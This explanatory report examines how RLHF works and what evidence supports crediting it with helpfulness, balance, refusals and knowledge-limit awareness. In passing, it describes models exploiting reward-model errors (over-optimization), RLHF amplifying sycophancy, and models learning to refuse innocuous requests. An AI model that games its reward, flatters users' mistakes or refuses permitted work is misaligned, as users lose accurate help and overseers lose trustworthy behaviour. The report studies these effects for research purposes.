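# Effects of RLHF on helpfulness, balance, refusals and awareness of the limits of knowledge: what the evidence shows

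## How RLHF works and the four effects credited to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method grew out of work in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019, and it became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT this way. Within weeks, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), in the essay *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, credited RLHF with four changes in OpenAI's newest models: more informative answers, more balanced answers, refusal of improper questions, and refusal of questions outside the models' knowledge. However, RLHF comes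 late in training, and the earlier stages also change how a model answers.

### From continuing text to answering questions

The first stage is pretraining. A developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, often billions of them) so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. A token is a word or part of a word. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals, an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

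Lambert also gives real outputs from two models. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Tülu 3 had gone through several kinds of further training, only some of them similar to RLHF, so the contrast shows their combined effect.

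Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of these further stages. The model trains on example prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective as before, except that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. The model learns the question-and-answer format at this stage. Each example trains it towards one particular answer, but contains no information about which other answers to avoid or how bad they would have been.

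To collect comparisons, the developer has the fine-tuned model write two or more answers to one prompt and asks a person which is best. Choosing the best answer is easier than writing an exemplary one, and people are more consistent when choosing between answers than when scoring them out of ten. Comparisons also let raters reward qualities they would struggle to put into a rule.

### Turning choices into a score

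Developers use people's choices between answers to train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

The mathematics comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Write *r*(*x*, *a*) for the score that the reward model gives to answer *a* on prompt *x*, and let the strength be exp(*r*), the number e raised to that score. The chance that a person prefers *a* to a rival answer *b* then works out as

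P(*a* beats *b*) = σ( *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) )

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, on average over all comparisons, the loss

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) )

with *a* now standing for the answer the person chose, *b* for the one the person rejected, and log for the natural logarithm.

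Suppose the reward model scores one answer at 2 and another at 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. If the rater chose that answer, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, the difference (chosen score minus rejected score) is −1, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong.

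Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A score therefore has no meaning on its own. Comparing the scores of two answers to the same prompt predicts which one a rater would pick, but does not measure whether either answer is true, safe or good. A false statement that raters fail to notice does not lower an answer's score.

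### Training against the score

In the last stage, the language model receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, which the reward model scores with a single number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. OpenAI and many others have used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. The reward model stands in for the human raters, who take no part in this stage.

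That substitution carries a risk. The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and on unfamiliar ones its scores can be badly wrong. A language model that chases the score without restraint will find those errors and exploit them, a failure that researchers call over-optimization. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises the average, over prompts *x* and the model's own answers *y*, of

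*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* on prompt *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model, normally the SFT model, gives to the same answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the model close to the starting model.

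The penalty for departing from the starting model can be small. OpenAI set β to 0.02 in its 2022 study. Suppose the starting model would give a certain answer once in a million tries, and the trained model gives it once in ten. The ratio is 100,000 and its logarithm is about 11.5, which multiplied by β gives a penalty of 0.23. A score advantage of 0.23 is enough to offset that, and by the sigmoid formula, raters would prefer an answer with that advantage only 56% of the time. A slight but consistent preference among raters can therefore produce a very strong tendency in the model.

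### The InstructGPT study

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard example of the whole procedure. It describes how OpenAI trained a family of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI published no comparable account of ChatGPT, but said in its announcement that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

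The team started from three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers'. Of the 19 who later answered a survey on their background, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The prompts came from the contractors and from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website, and more than 96% of the prompts were in English.

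| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

The SFT and reinforcement learning stages used different prompts as well as different methods. Contractors wrote nearly 90% of the SFT prompts, while all the reinforcement learning prompts came from customers.

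Ranking saved labour because putting four answers in order yields 6 pairs to compare, and nine answers yield 36. The reward model therefore trained on far more comparisons than prompts. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted within a single pass through the data, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. They used one reward model of 6 billion parameters for all three sizes of language model, partly because a larger one trained less stably. Reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer, so each prompt came up about eight times.

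All this took little computing compared with pretraining. The researchers report that the full procedure for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.

Two design details matter when using the study as evidence about RLHF. The researchers noticed early on that reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard language tasks, so they mixed pretraining text into that stage of training. The models they call InstructGPT were trained this way unless they say otherwise. Reinforcement learning also started from a different model than the SFT baseline. The baseline was trained on the example answers for 16 passes, while the starting model was trained on them for two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

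The instructions to raters also changed. While producing training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order and told raters to count "overly long or rambling answers" against a model. They did not train the models to refuse harmful requests. They listed refusals as a subject for later work and warned that a model might learn to refuse innocuous requests as well. RLHF as an algorithm therefore has no built-in tendency towards refusing or any other behaviour on the list of Fu and his co-authors. It amplifies the behaviour that raters reward, which depends a good deal on their instructions.

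Contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The main measure was a model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, meaning the share of comparisons in which judges preferred its answer. The other baselines were GPT-3 itself, GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, also judged answers, to check that the models had not merely learned the first group's tastes. Contractors in the first group agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so the data rarely show where people would have disagreed.

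### What else goes by the name of RLHF

Few developers now follow the 2022 recipe unchanged. The first major departure was direct preference optimization (DPO), which was published in May 2023 and spread that autumn with open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. DPO removes the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. It takes the reward model's loss and replaces the score *r*(*x*, *y*) with β · log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ], so that the language model's own probabilities act as the score. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. Developers like DPO because it is far simpler to run. However, the usual version uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers as it trains.

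In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, an AI system compares answers in place of people, using a short written list of principles. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes this as a generalisation of RLHF that essentially replaces human feedback with AI feedback, and as a way to train a harmless assistant without people having to label harmful outputs. Human preferences still affect the judgments through the wording of the principles and what the judging model learned in its own training.

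Some tasks don't need preference judgments. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Lambert and others named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in their work on Tülu 3 in late 2024. Their recipe used about a million SFT examples, mostly written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and finally a short run on about 10,000 checkable problems. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied mainly on checkable rewards and used preference reward models only in its last stage, where it combined the two. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and then teaching a single final model to match them all.

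Lambert observes that "RLHF" is now used loosely for several overlapping approaches. In a model card, "RLHF" may refer to DPO on comparisons made by another model, with no human rater and no reinforcement learning. It is safer to call the whole family of methods that learn from comparisons "preference training" and reserve "RLHF" for the version with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

### The four effects

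In December 2022, "RLHF" still meant roughly what OpenAI had described. On 11 December, Fu, then at the University of Edinburgh, and his co-authors released an essay based on work they did at the Allen Institute for AI. They compared text-davinci-002, which they described as a product of supervised tuning, with text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. From the difference, they inferred that RLHF was behind most of the new behaviour. Their full list of the effects they credited to RLHF is in a February 2023 copy of the essay, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*

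The first effect is "informative responses", a label based on the length of the answers. Text-davinci-003 usually wrote more than text-davinci-002, and ChatGPT wrote so much that users had to ask for a single sentence to get a short answer. The authors called this "a direct product of RLHF" but offered no evidence that the longer answers contained more useful information.

They used "impartial responses" to mean that ChatGPT tended to write "very balanced" answers about matters in which several parties have a stake, politics among them. This describes how single answers read, but leaves open whether the model would help two opposing sides equally well if each asked.

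The paper is more careful about the cause of "rejecting improper questions". It attributes this behavior to both a content filter, a separate program that screens text, and the model's own ability, induced by RLHF. It does not estimate how much each contributed, and a user sees only that no answer came.

The last effect, "rejecting questions outside its knowledge scope", impressed them most. Their example was ChatGPT turning down questions about events after June 2021. They took this to mean that the model could distinguish what it knew from what it did not without written rules. This surprised them because developers had meant RLHF to make answers safe, and their summary table has the words "(why?)" next to this ability. Refusals based on a cutoff date are weak evidence for their conclusion, because a model can learn to recite the date as it learns any other fact.

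The two RLHF models were less than a month old, and researchers could not yet query ChatGPT automatically, which made it awkward to test on standard benchmarks. Fu and colleagues therefore warned that their comparisons relied on "the collective experiences of the community" and were "not very statistically strict". They also invited readers to write in about any part that lacked strong enough evidence. This warning appears just above the list, but the entries themselves are unqualified, which makes them easier to repeat.

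Scale AI, which had supplied some of the InstructGPT contractors, repeated several of these claims in a blog post promoting its RLHF services. The post says that models trained with RLHF give longer answers and reject questions that are inappropriate or outside their knowledge, and that the newer models "understand their own scope very well". It cites Yao Fu on a related point but leaves out the warning. Its supporting chart plots how highly people rated various models with and without human feedback. These ratings don't show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge or people simply like its answers better.

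## When a change in behaviour can be credited to RLHF

Fu and his co-authors drew their conclusions about RLHF by comparing OpenAI's finished models with one another. They had neither the training data nor any intermediate checkpoints, so their case depends on how the models differed. In *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI gave text-davinci-002 supervised instruction tuning.
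2. OpenAI gave text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT instruction tuning with RLHF.
3. RLHF is "the most prominent difference" between these models.
4. So most of the new behaviours come from RLHF.

The conclusion follows only if no other difference could have caused the same behaviours. Calling a difference the "most prominent" doesn't rule out other causes, and which one seems most prominent depends partly on what OpenAI had made public.

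### What else differed between the models

Text-davinci-002 had already learned from human judgments of model outputs. Fu and colleagues note in the same essay that OpenAI had fine-tuned it on answers written by people and on its own answers that annotators had selected. Under this method, which OpenAI called FeedME, a model answer entered the training data only if labellers rated it 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* likewise reports that text-davinci-002 imitated demonstrations and highly scored samples, while text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO against a reward model. Comparing the two models therefore tests one way of using human ratings against another. If the selected samples had already made text-davinci-002's answers fuller or more careful, the comparison would understate the effect of training on human preferences.

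It is also unclear which models wrote the selected samples. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported asking Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project. Leike answered that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained those earlier models. If some of them had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 learned the behaviour of RLHF models by imitation, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring RLHF's effects.

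The post corrects a related mistake. Its author had been studying mode collapse in text-davinci-002, a tendency to fall back on the same few outputs, and for months had told dozens of people that it was an effect of RLHF, without anyone objecting. Several sources then told the author that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post on InstructGPT, had already mentioned in a footnote that the models on sale came from a "similar but slightly different" training method. The author still thought that RLHF could cause mode collapse, having seen examples in other models. If so, two different training methods can lead to mode collapse, and finding it in an RLHF model does not show that RLHF was necessary.

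The training data changed as well. OpenAI said at the time that it generally used the best datasets available when it trained each model, so even two models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. It published neither text-davinci-003's data nor ChatGPT's. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on dialogue, and the essay's summary table lists the method as tuning on dialogue with RLHF, which combines two changes. Example conversations written for a chat assistant could easily include polite refusals and balanced summaries. Supervised training on them would then produce both behaviours without reinforcement learning.

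ChatGPT's content filter also makes it harder to tell how many refusals to credit to RLHF. Suppose the filter blocks 80% of improper requests and the model declines half of the rest. Users would then see 90% of improper requests refused, although the model alone might decline only 50%.

Fu and colleagues did not apply their argument to every change. Text-davinci-003 was better than text-davinci-002 at in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). By the argument above, RLHF should have caused this too, but they were unsure and cited the InstructGPT paper's explanation that the improvement comes from mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, "not RLHF itself". In their final summary, they credit neutral, safe and informative answers to "alignment with human", and list supervised tuning and RLHF as two ways of achieving it. This claim is more defensible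 than the one in their list of RLHF's effects, but people repeat it less often.

### The choice of baseline

The InstructGPT study is better evidence because OpenAI tested an SFT model alongside the RLHF models. However, its best-known result on made-up facts does not include the SFT model.

Ouyang and colleagues examined closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain nothing that is missing from the input. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Nathan Lambert, writing in the newsletter Interconnects, pointed to the paper's bar chart as evidence that the reinforcement learning step had actually increased hallucinations over the instruction-tuned model. The numbers are in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, combined across model sizes:

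| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Lambert was right. InstructGPT made up information less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the SFT model. (Its rate is 17.2% in the post and 21% in the paper, a difference OpenAI doesn't explain.)

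Nearly all of the fall in toxicity, and about three quarters of the gain in appropriateness, had already appeared in the SFT model. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, SFT brought no gain and the whole improvement came with RLHF. Compared with the SFT model, InstructGPT shows one large improvement, one large deterioration and two small changes. Comparing it only with GPT-3 would make all four changes look like improvements due to RLHF.

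Even this comparison is imperfect, because the SFT model in the table is not the one from which reinforcement learning started. Some of the difference between the columns may come from that. Length could matter too, since raters marked each answer as containing made-up information or not, which gave a longer answer more chances to fail. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their SFT model was producing "very short or degenerate responses" on a separate toxicity test, and if it did the same here, it would have had fewer chances to make things up.

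The pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into reinforcement learning had a large effect of its own. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the smallest SFT model gave a true and informative answer to 27% of the TruthfulQA questions. RLHF without the pretraining text raised this to 52%, but RLHF with it, the version called InstructGPT, reached only 29%. At the largest size, the scores were 27% for SFT, 75% for RLHF without the pretraining text and 69% for InstructGPT. At the smallest size, the pretraining text cancelled most of the gain from RLHF, so someone who tested only that InstructGPT model would wrongly conclude that RLHF does almost nothing for truthfulness.

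Whether RLHF appears to make a model more truthful can depend on the metric. Ouyang and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With that instruction, 85% of the largest SFT model's answers were true, compared with 61% for the largest InstructGPT model. But only 21% of the SFT model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 32% for InstructGPT. The SFT model therefore avoided false statements more often, but it gave users true information less often.

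A prompt can also reduce the difference between a base model and an RLHF model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Two of the researchers then spent an hour each looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. When they added the better result before each request to GPT-3, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%.

Whether RLHF raises or lowers toxicity depends on the request. When asked to be respectful, the largest SFT and InstructGPT models had toxicity scores of 0.199 and 0.196. With no such instruction, the scores were 0.211 and 0.234, and when the models were asked for maximally biased and offensive text, they were 0.256 and 0.400. This is probably because RLHF made the model more obedient, which reduces toxicity when the request is for respectful text and increases it when the request is for offensive text.

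### How training changes the frequency of a trait

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, as the example of the penalty showed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, but the mathematics holds for any trait.

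Training, as described earlier, maximises the average score *r* minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Let *k* = 1/β, so that a larger *k* means stronger training. (Shapira and colleagues write β for this quantity, so their β is the inverse of the usual one.) For a given prompt, consider the distribution

π′(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*k* · *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of exp(*k* · *r*) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With some rearranging, the quantity that training maximises becomes

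(1/*k*) · log *Z* − (1/*k*) · KL(π ‖ π′)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π′ are identical, so π′ is the best result that training can reach. Ideal RLHF therefore multiplies the probability of every answer by a weight, exp(*k* · *r*), and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Now take any trait and let *g* measure how much of it an answer has. The average of *g* in the trained model, minus its average in the starting model, is

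Cov( *g*, exp(*k* · *r*) ) / *Z*

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and is positive when *g* and the weight tend to be high together. So training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is associated with high reward among those answers.

Some traits are either present or absent, like a refusal. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers with the trait, *W*₁ the average weight of those answers, and *W*₀ the average weight of the rest. Then *Z* = *p* · *W*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *W*₀, the share after training is *p* · *W*₁ / *Z*, and the change in the share works out as

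*p* · (1 − *p*) · (*W*₁ − *W*₀) / *Z*

The factor *p* · (1 − *p*) is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none of the answers have the trait, so a model that is already consistent on some question tends to change little. The same result is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the share with the trait divided by the share without it:

new odds = old odds × *W*₁ / *W*₀

In the simplest case, all answers with the trait get the same score, and all answers without it get a score lower by Δ. The odds that an answer has the trait are then multiplied by exp(*k* · Δ). If 10% of answers have the trait at first, the odds are 1 to 9. With *k* · Δ = 2, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4, and the share of answers with the trait rises to 45%.

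| Share before training | *k* · Δ = 1 | *k* · Δ = 2 | *k* · Δ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

OpenAI's β of 0.02 makes *k* equal to 50, so even the right-hand column corresponds to a score advantage of only 0.06. An answer with that advantage would win 51.5% of comparisons. In practice the effect will usually be smaller, because PPO only approximates the ideal result and may stop well short of it.

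A trait can also become more common without raters preferring it, if it tends to occur with something they like. Lambert observes that raters easily catch repeated phrases and silly formatting, but mostly have to guess whether a date is right. An error they miss does not lower an answer's rating. If such errors occur mainly in long, confident answers, and raters like those answers, training will make the errors more common too. This may partly explain why InstructGPT made up more information than the SFT model, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test it.

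Changing the strength of training can reverse its effect on a behaviour. Suppose that 10% of answers have some trait. Of these, 95% score 0.5 below the answers without the trait, and 5% score 2 above them, so the trait lowers the score on average. At *k* = 1, training reduces the share of answers with the trait from 10% to 9.5%. At *k* = 3, the few high-scoring answers become common enough to raise the share to 69%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. Two laboratories could therefore use the same comparisons and the same reward model, choose different penalties, and report opposite effects of RLHF.

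In their own experiments on sycophancy, the difference in average reward correctly predicted whether best-of-*N* sampling, which picks the answer that a reward model scores highest out of several, would make agreement with users' mistakes more or less common. Best-of-*N* uses a reward model without changing the language model.

The odds rule also applies to text-davinci-002. Suppose labellers gave full marks to 20% of answers with a trait and 10% of answers without it. Selecting the answers with full marks doubles the odds of the trait, so if 10% of all answers had it, 18% of the selected answers do. A model that imitates the selected answers will move towards 18%. Supervised training on highly rated samples therefore changes behaviour in the same direction as reinforcement learning, though usually less far, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may have differed only in degree.

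### Whether RLHF unlocks abilities or adds them

Fu and colleagues also maintained that RLHF had only unlocked the abilities, which were "intrinsically within the model, not injected by RLHF". OpenAI had written much the same in its January 2022 post on InstructGPT, reasoning that the new training had a limited ability to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Fu and colleagues relied on the same comparison. Lambert also lists adding base capabilities among the things that people wrongly expect of RLHF.

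The mathematics partly supports the claim that RLHF only brings out abilities already within the model. Ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. But a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any string of tokens. In this sense, a correct proof of an unsolved theorem is "within the model", and so is every wrong proof. The claim is informative only when it comes with a measure of how often the starting model shows the ability.

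Some abilities already appear often before RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues show InstructGPT giving a sensible but not quite correct explanation of the purpose of a list in a piece of code, next to a useless answer from GPT-3. They add that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time. When an ability already appears that often, making it more reliable is clearly unlocking. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in other languages, although nearly all its training prompts were in English. The few prompts in other languages seem unlikely to have taught it those languages.

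Rare abilities are harder to classify. At OpenAI's settings, a score advantage of 0.28 could, in the ideal case, raise a behaviour from one answer in a million to more than half of all answers. Few people would say the original model had that ability. In practice, such a large increase would be difficult to achieve, because the model is rewarded only for answers it writes. In OpenAI's 256,000 training episodes, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per episode would probably never have appeared, unless rewards for related answers had first made it more likely.

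The argument from size is also weaker than it looks, because less than 2% of the compute is enough to teach a model a few facts. ChatGPT needs one such fact, its cutoff date, to refuse questions about events after June 2021. Web text written before a model exists cannot include that model's cutoff date, so the developer probably has to supply it later, in training examples or in an instruction placed before the conversation. The ability that Fu and colleagues found most surprising may therefore have two sources. The date is new information, but the base model may already have some internal signal of whether it knows an answer, which training could teach it to act on.

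A researcher can test whether RLHF added an ability or made an existing one more reliable by sampling the starting model hundreds of times on the same question, giving it worked examples in the prompt, or using best-of-*N*. If the ability appears often under these conditions, RLHF made it more reliable. If it doesn't, either training added something or the researcher has not found the right prompt, and the second explanation is difficult to rule out. For Fu's claim about the limits of knowledge, the most useful measurement is how closely a base model's confidence matches its accuracy.

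### Comparing checkpoints of one model

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training a model themselves and testing it after each stage. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did this with four open base models: Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned each model on the answers that raters had chosen, then trained two versions from that SFT checkpoint, one with PPO and one with DPO.

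They measured five aspects of trustworthiness and averaged the changes from the base model over all four models and both methods:

| Aspect | What they measured | Change from base model | Where most of it arose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Failure to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better | SFT, then further gains from PPO and DPO |
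| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, as multiple choice | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing personal details that the user asked it to protect | Leakage up 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a sentence | Negligible | Slight rise after SFT, then a fall |

Li and colleagues count SFT as the first step of RLHF, so their headline figures include its effects. If "RLHF" means only the training on comparisons, it is not the main cause of the increase in bias or the loss of truthfulness. A reader who relies on the abstract would get this wrong, although the paper clearly separates the stages.

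Its explanation for toxicity fits the mechanism described above. Of the answers that raters chose, 5.7% were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT imitates the chosen answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO also use the contrast with the rejected answers, which were more often highly toxic, so they bring toxicity back down.

The results on bias and ethics are harder to interpret because both tests use yes-or-no questions. A model scores badly on bias if it says yes when asked whether it agrees with a stereotype, and badly on ethics if it says no when asked whether a wrong action is against human morality. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore score worse on bias and better on ethics, even if its attitudes and moral judgment had not changed. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the increase in bias. It could also explain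 the one clear improvement in their study, where the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. All 983 actions were wrong, so the test could not distinguish a model that recognises wrong actions from one that always says yes.

In each privacy test, the user gave the model a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it back. Repeating it breaks the user's earlier instruction but follows the latest one, and nobody else learns anything. The models repeated the information more often after PPO and DPO, which suggests that they had become more compliant but is weaker evidence that they would expose one person's data to another.

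Much of the damage from SFT may come from the data. Lambert had warned in his newsletter against this practice of using the preferred answers in Anthropic's dataset as examples to imitate, because many of them are muddled and can make a model less capable. A preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so it may not be good enough to imitate.

On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found a loss in truthfulness after RLHF, whereas OpenAI had found a large gain. Li and colleagues used far smaller models than the largest InstructGPT model, and their training comparisons came from different raters with different instructions. They also used multiple-choice questions, while OpenAI had its models write answers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues expect the same trends in larger models, but they tested none above 7 billion parameters. The two studies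 give good reason not to treat the effect of RLHF on truthfulness as a single quantity.

Li and colleagues also tried to trace the changes to particular training examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test item would change if one training example were weighted slightly more. Many of the examples they identified look like plausible causes, but they did not retrain the models without those examples, so the estimates remain unconfirmed.

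Developers of open models sometimes also publish results for each stage. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares checkpoints after DPO with those after the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At the smaller size, the final stage improved scores on MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The final stage started from the DPO checkpoints, so this comparison avoids the mismatch between baseline and starting point in the InstructGPT study.

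It has a different weakness, which is how the final checkpoint was chosen. The team tested the model every 100 training steps and chose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval, two of the three benchmarks that improved. Benchmark scores are noisy. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about one and a half standard deviations above the average by luck alone. The gains may well be real, but their reported size is probably somewhat too large.

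The final stage of Tülu 3's training rewarded the model for correct answers and for following instructions, without using human preferences, so it was reinforcement learning but not RLHF. Someone who compared the finished model with its SFT checkpoint would see the combined effect of preference training and verifiable rewards, and could easily credit preference training with changes that the verifiable rewards caused. The same problem arises with most recent assistants, whose developers use both methods.

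### What a clean test needs

The experiment should start with several copies of one SFT checkpoint. One copy goes through RLHF. Another trains for just as long on the same prompts, but imitates answers picked at random from those the raters compared. Without this second copy, researchers can't tell whether a change came from the preferences or from new prompts, since SFT and RLHF may use different ones, as they did in the InstructGPT study. A third copy could imitate only the answers that raters chose. If it behaved like the RLHF copy, selecting good answers would be enough to produce the change, and reinforcement learning would add little. Fu and colleagues needed this comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

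Changing the preferences is even more informative. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. They could have tested this by having raters judge the same pairs of answers with and without that instruction, then training a model on each set of choices. If only the model trained with the instruction hedged, that would have traced the hedging to the instruction. Repeating the training with several values of β would show how the behaviour changes as the penalty weakens.

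Researchers should test all copies with the same prompts and sampling settings, and without filters or hidden instructions. They should sample enough answers from the starting checkpoint to estimate how common the behaviour already was, especially if it was rare. Every test that rewards a refusal or a "yes" needs matching items where that response is wrong. Researchers should also fix the rule for choosing the final checkpoint before they see the test scores, and repeat the training with different random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave differently.

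Of the studies above, the one by Li and colleagues comes closest to this design, since PPO and DPO both started from the same SFT checkpoint. But it had no copy that received the same extra training without preferences, and it used only one set of comparisons. It can therefore show at which stage a behaviour changed, but not which of the raters' preferences, if any, caused the change.

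## Detail, length and helpfulness

An answer's length, the amount of relevant information in it and its helpfulness are separate things, though Fu and his co-authors called the answers of RLHF models "informative" because they were long. Length is the number of words or tokens, and relevant information is the number of correct points that bear on the question. Helpfulness also depends on what the user already knows, what they are trying to do and how much time they have to read.

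Take the question "How long should I boil an egg?" and three possible answers:

| Answer | Words | Relevant points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sentence: seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one | 12 | 2 |
| A useful page: the same times, plus when to start the clock, what to change for large or cold eggs, why it takes longer in the mountains and how to stop the cooking | 250 | 8 |
| A padded page: the same times, plus praise for the question, a history of breakfast and a closing summary | 250 | 2 |

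The one-sentence answer is best for someone already at the stove, but someone at 3,000 metres needs the useful page, because water boils there at about 90°C and seven minutes is too short. Nobody needs the padded page, but a rater in a hurry may prefer it to the one-sentence answer because it looks thorough. That preference counts towards the win rate like any other, so a higher win rate can come from more words, more information or a better fit with what users need.

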